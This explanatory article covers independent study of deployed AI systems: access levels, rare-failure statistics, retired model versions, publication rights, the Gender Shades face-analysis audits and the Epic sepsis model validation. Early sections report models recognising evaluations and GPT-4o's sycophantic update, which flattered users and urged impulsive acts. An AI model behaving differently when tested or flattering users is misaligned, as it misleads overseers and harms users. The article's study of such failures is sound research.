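# Academic research on failures in deployed AI systems: access, legal protection and the right to publish

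## What independent study of a deployed system requires

In academic research on deployed AI systems, people outside the company that built or runs a system study how it behaves once customers, patients or the public use it. University researchers have studied face-analysis software, hospital prediction tools, social media feeds and chatbots this way and found many failures. They usually don't control the system or its data, and the operator sets the terms for testing it. What they can establish therefore depends heavily on what the operator lets them see, and others can use their findings only if the researchers are allowed to publish.

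The field distinguishes flaws from incidents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A chatbot that gives a dangerous drug dose when a question is worded a certain way has a flaw from the day of its release, even if no one has been harmed. An incident occurs when a patient gets that answer and acts on it. Outsiders can look for flaws by testing the system, but they need some information about real use to learn of incidents.

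### Why failures surface after release

Test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while large language models in use process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A behavior too rare to appear in the test can therefore occur among users every day, even if the test prompts perfectly resemble the users' prompts.

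Somebody has to think of a failure before writing a test for it, and test writers tend to choose prompts that are hard or that caused trouble before. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists both problems and adds that models have become better at recognizing tests. When OpenAI had its model GPT-5.2 sort conversations into real use and evaluation, the model labeled almost all the items from traditional test sets as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. If a model has detected a test, its good behavior there is weak evidence of how it behaves with users.

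OpenAI documented one such miss in detail. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the formal evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout. The failure was not rare, so catching it probably required a test for sycophancy rather than ten times as many prompts in the existing tests.

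### What universities bring and what they lack

A university group has no product to sell. It can also bring knowledge that a developer may not have. A psychiatrist can judge whether a reply to a suicidal patient is dangerous, and an emergency physician knows which alarms a ward will ignore. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their systems, particularly when people use them in settings the developers did not anticipate. Peer review exposes a study's methods to criticism before publication, though it is an imperfect check. Academics also have a bias of their own, because a study that finds a striking failure is easier to publish than one that finds no problems.

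Independent study also requires time. A doctoral student can spend two years on one system. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two specialist evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Above all, universities lack the operator's usage logs, which record what real users asked and what the system did. They also have less computing power than the companies they study, and their grants end on schedules unrelated to product changes. Few research groups have a lawyer to consult, which matters because a product's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a broad reading of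 such terms can deter people from looking for flaws at all. Their remedy includes a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith within stated rules. A technical safe harbor would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension.

### Levels of access

Access comes in several kinds, and each opens a different question.

| Access | What the researcher can do | Question it can answer |
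|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Send inputs and read outputs | Does this failure exist, and what provokes it? |
| A fixed model version | Query the same model again months later | Does the result hold when someone repeats the test? |
| Configuration and documentation | Read the hidden instructions, filter settings, training-data descriptions and internal test results | What exactly was under test, and do the company's claims about it hold? |
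| Usage logs | Read records of real use | How often does the failure occur, and to whom? |
| Internals | Inspect the model's parameters and calculations, or retrain it | What produces the failure, and what do the safeguards hide? |
| Staff | Interview employees and read records of decisions | What did the company know, and why did it release the system? |

Operators generally grant the earlier kinds of access more readily than the later ones, but a researcher can have a later kind without an earlier one. A hospital may have complete records of a tool's use but know nothing about its internals.

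*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under study and works regardless of the system's internals. One reproducible output is enough to prove that a failure exists, but proving that a failure does not exist is much harder, so researchers have reason to seek more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is compatible with the first paper, since queries can be necessary for an audit without being enough for a thorough one. Charnock and colleagues add that testers who have only the public product face filters that can hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits that may prevent them from collecting a statistically meaningful sample.

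Configuration matters because a product name covers many systems. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which spans several model families, versions and modes, and which people reach through a website, a programming interface (API) or other companies' software. A flaw in one combination may be absent from another. Without documentation of the configuration, a researcher may not be able to tell whether a bad answer came from the model, the operator's hidden instructions or a filter that failed.

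Staff can tell researchers things that querying the system would not reveal. In the sycophancy episode, testers had voiced unease before the launch, which the public knows because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

Suppose a chatbot fails badly in one conversation out of 10,000. A service with a million conversations a day would have about 100 of these failures daily. If a research team runs 1,000 test conversations, drawn at random from the same mix as real use, the chance that none of them fails badly is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90.5%. The team therefore has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure even once. With 10,000 tests, that chance rises to only 63%.

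Now turn the question round. The team has seen no failures and wants to say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate lies below some level *p*. It needs enough tests, *n*, that a system failing at rate *p* would have produced a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is approximately e^(−*np*), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A run of 1,000 tests without a failure supports only the claim that the rate is below 3 in 1,000, thirty times the actual rate in the example. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a study from OpenAI, worked at this scale. In its samples of roughly 100,000 conversations, a failure needed a true rate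 of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

Access to a model's internals can shorten the work. A researcher who can read the probabilities a model assigns to its possible words can compute the chance that a given prompt produces a specific harmful reply, without sampling thousands of replies. Jones and colleagues used such probabilities to forecast risk. They measured the chance of a harmful output for each of several hundred prompts, fitted a curve to the ten riskiest, and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast misuse at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That margin is wide, but such a forecast is still much better than no warning. Like the rule of three, the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts in use.

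Outside researchers can't tell from their tests alone how often users meet a failure. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations about medication doses and never otherwise. A pharmacologist who asks it 1,000 questions about doses will see around ten failures and can report the 1% rate with some confidence. If 5% of all conversations concern doses, users meet the failure in one conversation in 2,000. If only 0.1% do, they meet it in one in 100,000. The pharmacologist's data fit both cases, and more tests on the same topic won't show which is right. That requires knowing the share of real conversations that concern doses, which is in the operator's logs.

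Public data can fill part of the gap. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to release in exchange for free use of ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll took a random sample of it, had newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each conversation, and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's private traffic. For three recent models, the estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Across the study, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about eleven, so if the estimate is one in 10,000, the actual rate could be anywhere from about one in 900 to one in 110,000. The errors were some 37 times larger for six kinds of failure tied to tool use and multi-step tasks than for the rest, which is a serious limitation now that companies sell so many of their models as agents. Measuring these errors required private logs,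 so an outsider who applies WildChat to another company's chatbot cannot check whether the same margins hold.

### Versions that change or vanish

An operator can change a system without changing its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 questions. Each question asked whether a number was prime and told the model to reason step by step; half the numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called nearly every number composite, which was correct about half the time. It had also largely stopped showing any reasoning, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. The result is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 had stopped following an instruction on which its March score depended than that it had lost mathematical ability. Over the same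 months, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

A researcher who published the March figure and another who tried to confirm it on the June version would have got different results without either making a mistake. Chen and colleagues could trace the difference because OpenAI still offered both dated versions through its API. Users of a consumer product often can't choose which version they use. During the sycophancy episode, ChatGPT went from the old GPT-4o to the update, then to the update with altered hidden instructions, then back to the old version within about six days. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. A researcher who tested the chatbot that weekend could not have repeated the test on the public product a week later.

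A study can no longer be repeated once the vendor retires the model it used. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) traced 8,931 mentions of specific models in 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of the mentions, the vendor had retired the model by the date of publication or was due to do so within two years. Only 2.9% involved a model already gone on publication day, so most papers are repeatable when published and stop being so later. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.5 sixteen months after its release, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after the withdrawal. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) returned in August 2026 to fifteen models it had tested in May and June, and found that ten had disappeared from the service.

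Some replications fail for reasons that are not the vendor's fault. Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, started from 69 articles that used OpenAI services and partially reproduced two. Most of the obstacles could affect any empirical study in the field, and only the retirement of models was specific to commercial language models. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend that researchers prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download and archive, when a result must stay repeatable for years. This is sensible advice for researchers who use a language model as an instrument, but it does not help those who study the product that patients or customers use.

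### The right to publish

Under a fairly settled rule, universities let a company that pays for research read the paper before publication, for a limited time, to protect confidential information and patentable inventions. The company may comment on the paper but may not veto it. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* permits a delay "not to exceed 90 days" for patenting or sponsor review, provided there is no basis at the outset to expect that the sponsor would try to suppress the results. Harvard University's *Policy on Publications* (2011) lets sponsors have a manuscript "up to thirty (30) days" in advance, with thirty more when necessary, after which publication goes ahead. University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* rules out any restriction that conveys "veto or censorship authority" and caps the total delay at 90 days.

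Even a permitted ninety-day delay in publication can leave findings about a live product out of date. GPT-4's score on prime numbers fell sharply over about the same length of time.

The larger difficulty is that these rules concern sponsors, and a company that provides access may not be one. It may provide only credentials and a confidentiality agreement, and no money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. It also reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. A university can refuse to sign such a contract, but its researchers then have only the public interface and whatever data they can gather without the company.

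### Why operators set limits, and what access costs in independence

Operators have real reasons to be cautious about giving researchers access. The most obvious is user privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and did not agree to have strangers read it. Another is misuse. GovAI's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* observes that keeping a model behind an online interface makes misuse substantially easier to prevent and the model easier to sell. Charnock and colleagues describe the risks of deeper access. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safety filters learns how to get around them, and a leak would give attackers that knowledge. Word probabilities can reveal trade secrets such as the size of a model. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Providing access also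 takes staff time to set up accounts, vet people and answer questions.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can likely manage the security and staffing problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a single liaison officer. That seems plausible for documents and model internals, though they concede that some tools for private computation must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. None of the listed reasons is a strong argument against keeping an old version available to researchers on the same terms as before, where the main objection is cost.

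Researchers who gain access to a deployed system also acquire a relationship with the company. Longpre and Appel place evaluations on a spectrum: first-party work by the developer, second-party work under contract to it, and third-party work by people with no contract. Access tends to shrink from first-party to third-party work. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, give an example from driverless cars. Public databases in the United States record crashes, but crash counts are a poor measure of risk without the number of miles driven, since a company with more cars on the road will have more crashes to report. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has the mileage. An analysis of 7.14 million of its miles without a human driver could therefore compare crash rates with human benchmarks, which the public databases alone do not allow, but it relied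 on data from a company with an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues do not dismiss the analysis for that reason. They ask for open methods and for independent replication where feasible, though replication often isn't feasible when a company holds the mileage data privately.

The WildChat study is similar, since OpenAI employees used the company's logs to validate a method for judging its models. An embedded assessment gives an outside evaluator employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. This narrows the gap between what the evaluator and the company know, but the evaluator still depends on the company's continued consent. Brundage and colleagues propose to protect such evaluators with compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement, waiting periods before anyone moves between auditor and company, and ways of paying auditors that rely less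 on the companies they audit.

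## Face-analysis audits through public interfaces, 2018–2020

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did not need the companies' consent to test three commercial face-analysis products in the spring of 2017. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++, each offered developers an API that took a photograph and returned a prediction of the person's gender. According to MIT News, Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, began the investigation after she happened to notice, while building an art installation, that one of the programs seemed to track some faces worse than others. Their study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), relied on black-box access alone. The companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures on existing benchmarks and did not describe the training data.

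### A benchmark of parliamentarians

The test sets of the time could not have shown whether the products worked equally well for everyone. Buolamwini and Gebru labeled the faces in two of them by skin type and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, or about 22, so a gender classifier could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

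They therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and people in the three African and three Nordic countries tend to have skin colors near opposite ends of the human range. The portraits were also easy to use because governments had posted them under permissive licenses and the people in them were public figures.

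Buolamwini and Gebru classified skin type with the Fitzpatrick scale, six categories that dermatologists use to classify skin and judge cancer risk. They chose it over race because skin color varies widely within a race and racial categories differ between countries. Three annotators labeled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The study then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", so a label that was off by one type would usually not change a portrait's group. They acknowledge that the scale is coarse at the dark end. Their gender labels came from names, titles and appearance, and had only two values because the products returned only two.

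### Error rates by skin type and gender

The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each product assigned to the wrong gender.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The paper calls these figures one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them the share of wrong answers among all the faces a product labeled "female" or "male". They appear instead to be the share of people in each group whom the product misclassified. IBM's error rates for about 271 darker women and 318 darker men combine to the 22.4% reported in the paper for all darker faces only if they were calculated this way.

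The products' overall accuracy of 88% to 94% hid most of this disparity. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the error rate reached 47% for women of some darker skin types, close to a coin toss. That figure is based on a subset of the 271 darker-skinned women, so it is less certain than the figures in the table.

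The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. They did this to check whether photograph quality explained the gap. Nearly all the lighter faces came from Europe, whose parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits with less variation in pose, and nearly all the darker ones came from Africa. In the South African portraits, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Some of these groups are very small (by the rule of three, zero errors on about 27 lighter women is compatible with a true error rate of around one in ten), but the errors on darker women are far too many to be due to chance.

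The South African check makes it unlikely that poor photography caused the errors, but it doesn't establish that skin color itself did. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. They couldn't test this from outside.

Gender Shades was not quite as independent as it is often assumed to be. Gebru, one of its two authors, worked for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's product made the fewest errors of those tested. Nothing in the method suggests favoritism, and anyone could have sent the same portraits to the same services.

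### Publishing, then testing again

On December 19, 2017, the auditors sent the paper to the three companies with the company names removed. The public learned the results and the companies' names 52 days later, on February 9, 2018. The auditors modeled this process on coordinated disclosure in computer security, where a vendor hears of a flaw before the public does. They chose the waiting period, and no company had a contractual right to extend it or to edit the paper.

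IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test with the same portraits on August 21, 2018. They added Kairos and Amazon, which the first study had not named. Kairos was a small firm whose chief executive had publicly discussed the findings, and Amazon was promoting its Rekognition service to police. According to Do (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji did the work as an undergraduate summer intern, which suggests that this kind of access requires few resources.

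| Product | Darker women, May 2017 (% wrong) | Darker women, August 2018 (% wrong) | All faces, August 2018 (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

Error rates for products from the three companies named in 2018 fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women. They fell by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men, for whom they were already close to zero. The drop was 12 to 14 points for darker-skinned people as a whole and at most 4 points for lighter-skinned people. All five products still had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women, and IBM's still misclassified about one in six of them.

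IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is fairly direct evidence that the audit prompted the improvements. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Their results in August 2018 resembled those of the named companies a year earlier, as one would expect if public naming had sped up the repairs. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving at the same rate from a worse start.

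A company could also have tuned its product to the benchmark. The auditors didn't share the benchmark with anyone between the two audits, but the first paper described it well enough for a company to rebuild it from parliamentary websites, and IBM ran its own replication. A low error rate in the second audit therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate on other faces.

It is unclear whether the vendors' terms of service allowed these audits. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a clause in the Face++ terms that disclaims any warranty of accuracy, but do not report whether any vendor permitted or prohibited testing. The auditors knew that using a product beyond its advertised purpose might breach its terms or US anti-hacking law. This was partly why they tested developer interfaces, where they could submit photographs and read the labels as a paying developer would. Amazon later attacked the follow-up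 study at length but did not complain that it had breached Amazon's terms. One company's toleration in one dispute gave later researchers no assurance that their own tests would be tolerated.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon replied in late January 2019, the day after the follow-up results appeared. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, AWS, called the study misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected mainly to the task, the confidence threshold and the version of Rekognition tested.

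Wood distinguished facial analysis, which estimates attributes such as gender or whether a person is smiling, from facial recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. Police use facial recognition to look for suspects. Wood wrote that Rekognition's two features used different technology and different training data, so errors in one do not indicate errors in the other. *Note to Press* (2019), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, criticized journalists for conflating the two.

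Buolamwini responded in a long post, summarized in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She argued that all systems that process faces need checks for harmful bias, that facial analysis and face matching both depend on first detecting a face, and that police can use a gender label to narrow a search. These are good reasons to test facial analysis, but Amazon was right that an error rate for gender classification is not an error rate for face matching. Amazon's objection doesn't affect the study's finding, because the study reported how often Rekognition got gender wrong, and Amazon was selling gender classification.

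The objection about confidence thresholds has more substance. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Wood wrote that results were much different at the recommended threshold. The auditors had set no threshold and used whichever gender Rekognition rated more likely. IBM's replication shows how much a threshold can matter. IBM counted only answers with confidence above 99% and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women, where the auditors had found 17.0%.

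But a confidence threshold lowers the error rate by discarding the answers that fall below it. *Gender Shades* had plotted IBM's confidence scores, which were close to 1 for lighter faces and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker women. A 99% cutoff on such scores would leave many more darker women than lighter-skinned people without an answer, and the error rate would not count those missing answers. The threshold therefore affects the reported gap, and some of the unequal treatment probably remains in the form of missing answers. Much also depends on whether customers apply the threshold. The 99% that Wood cited was Amazon's advice to police on matching faces, but a spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, which used Rekognition, told reporters that the office did not set or "utilize a confidence threshold". The office later added that it used the software only for leads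 and that officers made the decisions.

Amazon made what it called significant improvements in November 2018, after the August test and before publication. Its objection that the test used an older version is fair with regard to the product on sale in January 2019, but it does not make the August measurement wrong. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version.

Wood also said that Amazon could not reproduce the results, but the tests he described used the latest version. For gender classification, Amazon had used more than 12,000 images of men and women, 1,000 of each from six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The post gives no error rates and doesn't report results separately for women and men within each group, the breakdown in which the auditors had found the problem. For matching, Amazon compared parliamentary photographs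 with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. It did not report how many true matches the same threshold rejected, so the absence of false matches doesn't show whether the system could find true ones.

In April 2019, 26 researchers defended the auditors in an open letter and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had recently won the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. VentureBeat reported that the researchers accused Wood and a colleague of misrepresenting the study and the state of the field. The letter gave the auditors, an undergraduate and a graduate student, some standing they may have needed against a company of Amazon's size, but it included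 no new measurements of Rekognition.

### A later test and the unaudited tasks

In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no one had audited before, on photographs of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). Amazon's system now classified gender correctly 99.75% of the time, with a gap of half a percentage point between its best and worst groups. This supports Amazon's claim that newer versions were better, although celebrity portraits are probably easier to classify than most photographs, and a vendor may well have trained on pictures of the same people. Clarifai's gap between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 19.1 percentage points.

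The same test covered age. Allowing a margin of eight years, Microsoft's accuracy for darker women was 29.5 points below that for its best group, and Amazon's was 29.1 points below. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to repair only the task under audit, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Clarifai, which had not been audited before, had a smaller age gap (11.2 points) than either of the others, though it was also the least accurate overall. The results do support the conclusion that customers could infer very little about a system's performance on age from its success on gender.

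To address the shortage of varied faces, IBM created Diversity in Faces, a dataset of a million images taken from photographs that users had posted on Flickr. The licenses permitted reuse, but neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to the photographs' use in a facial recognition dataset.

### NIST's tests and the limits on police sales

Addressing Amazon's point about the task required a study of matching itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that has long tested face recognition, published one in December 2019. Unlike the auditors, NIST received the software from its developers, and it ran the software on photographs that the developers did not hold. The study covered 189 algorithms from a majority of the industry. In one-to-one matching of photographs, false positives were 10 to 100 times more frequent for Asian and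 African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates.

A false positive here means that the software mistakes two different people for the same person, which in a police search can direct suspicion at the wrong person. The ratios are alarming, but they do not show the absolute rates, and a hundredfold difference between two tiny rates may matter less than a twofold difference between large ones. The NIST study confirmed the auditors' broader worry about the industry with a more suitable test, but it did not measure Amazon's own product. NIST needed software that it could run itself, and Wood had written that Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside Amazon's cloud.

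NIST has continued this work, testing algorithms that developers submit voluntarily. In 2023 it split its testing into one program for recognition and another for analysis tasks such as estimating age. It publishes error rates for one-to-one algorithms by sex, age group and region of birth, so buyers can compare how much each product's error rates vary between groups.

In June 2020, during the protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market and shut down its interface. Amazon announced a pause of at least a year in police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its own until Congress passed a law on the technology. The timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause. The audits had helped build pressure before then, since Amazon shareholders, civil rights groups and then-Senator Kamala Harris had all cited *Gender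 Shades* in letters about these products. The separate effects of the protests and the audits cannot be measured, and there were other pressures too, such as San Francisco's May 2019 ban on the city's own use of facial recognition.

### What the interface could not reveal

The auditors could not see the training data. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all attributed their improvements mainly to better data, but outsiders could not check what the companies had added or whether changes to the algorithms had also helped. Raji and colleagues learned a little about the systems' internals by studying the lists of celebrities that the products could name. Clarifai gave customers its full list of 10,000 names, and 74% of the celebrities were white. Using a dataset that Microsoft had released, the researchers estimated that 37% of the celebrities on its list were white. Amazon did not disclose its list.

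The auditors knew what Rekognition returned when nobody set a threshold, but they could not tell how many police forces left it unset, which version each one ran, or what officers did with a weak match. The little that became public about customers' use came from reporters' questions and freedom-of-information requests. One request produced a message from an analyst in Clackamas County, Oregon, who called Rekognition's documentation "very lacking or wrong".

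No test through the interface could measure error in police use, because that depends on the photographs officers submit, the people in the database and what happens after a match. Buolamwini told the committee in 2019 that US police forces did not publish figures on such errors. In Britain, the South Wales force reported that 91% of its system's matches between May 2017 and March 2018 were wrong, with more than 2,400 innocent people misidentified. That 91% is a share of alerts, not of faces scanned. Because few people in a crowd are on a watchlist, it can be very high even when the software rarely errs on any one face. The figure came from the force's own records, and an outside researcher could not have produced it through the interface.

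## The Epic sepsis model, tested on a hospital's own records

A hospital can study how the prediction tools it buys perform in use because it records each patient's scores and later outcome, whereas the researchers who audited face-analysis software could only measure the software's errors outside of use. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan used such hospital records to test the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool from Epic Systems, a large American maker of electronic health record software. At the alert setting that the university's hospital had adopted, the tool missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

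Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment reduces deaths, so hospitals want to identify sepsis before the signs are obvious.

### What hospitals received

Epic released the model in 2018 as part of the record software its customers already used. Every 15 minutes, the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient from data in their record, and it can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. The first version was a penalized logistic regression, a formula that gives each piece of patient data a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. The penalty discourages large weights, to keep the formula from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Epic built it using data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests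 Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Hundreds of hospitals installed the model before anyone independent of Epic published a validation of it. The model was proprietary, and the evidence for its accuracy came from Epic's internal documentation and from data that Epic reported jointly with researchers at some health systems. Epic had little commercial reason to publish more. The federal requirement to tell users what data a predictive tool was trained on and how its developer validated it took effect only in 2025.

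### The Michigan validation

External validation means testing a prediction model on patients from places that did not supply its development data. Hospitals differ in their patients, laboratory routines and record-keeping, so a model may have learned patterns that hold only where it was built. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) used the case to show why such tests are needed in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published alongside the Michigan study.

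In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis with criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, and found it in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 6.6%.

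The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic's figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63.

The AUC does not show how many alerts a ward should expect, so the team counted the hospitalizations in which a patient's score reached the hospital's own threshold of 6. That threshold was within the range Epic suggested, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A patient whose score reached 6 several times during one stay counted once. The paper reports 6,971 hospitalizations with an alert and 1,709 sepsis cases without one, and the other cells of this table are calculated by subtraction.

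| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All hospitalizations | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model identified 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total, and 843 of those involved sepsis, so its positive predictive value, the share of flags that were correct, was 12%. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The workload could be higher in practice because the software can alert more than once during a stay.

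The same counts show that staff learned little from an alert. Before looking at the score, they could assume a 6.6% chance of sepsis for any patient. That chance rose to 12.1% with an alert and fell only to 5.4% without one.

Many of the 843 patients were also already getting treatment. Wong and colleagues found that the model had flagged only 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert. The other 660 received timely antibiotics, and the alert can have helped them only if it prompted the treatment.

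Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but had defined sepsis by billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals assign these codes to charge for care, so the codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began or whether an undiagnosed patient had it. A model can therefore predict billing codes fairly well and still be of little help to a nurse deciding which patient to see first.

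### Epic's reply and the later tests

Epic replied that the results depend on the threshold a hospital chooses and on tuning the tool locally before use. The threshold does affect the alert figures. A lower threshold at Michigan would have missed fewer than 67% of the cases but interrupted staff more often, and a higher one would have done the reverse. But the AUC of 0.63 summarizes the scores over all possible thresholds, so choosing a different threshold could not have raised it.

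Local tuning could not have changed the AUC, because hospitals could not alter the formula. The first version had fixed coefficients that were the same at every hospital, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A hospital could adjust the threshold and decide who received the alerts, but could not refit the model to its own patients.

Studies elsewhere mostly had results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients or encounters, and found an AUC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance. Across published validations, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The model could therefore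 reach Epic's figure at some hospitals, but another hospital could not predict its own results from either Epic's figure or Michigan's.

It is harder to establish whether the score predicted sepsis or only reflected what doctors already suspected. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order looks accurate in a study but gives the doctor no new information. Researchers can check for this by counting only the scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test.

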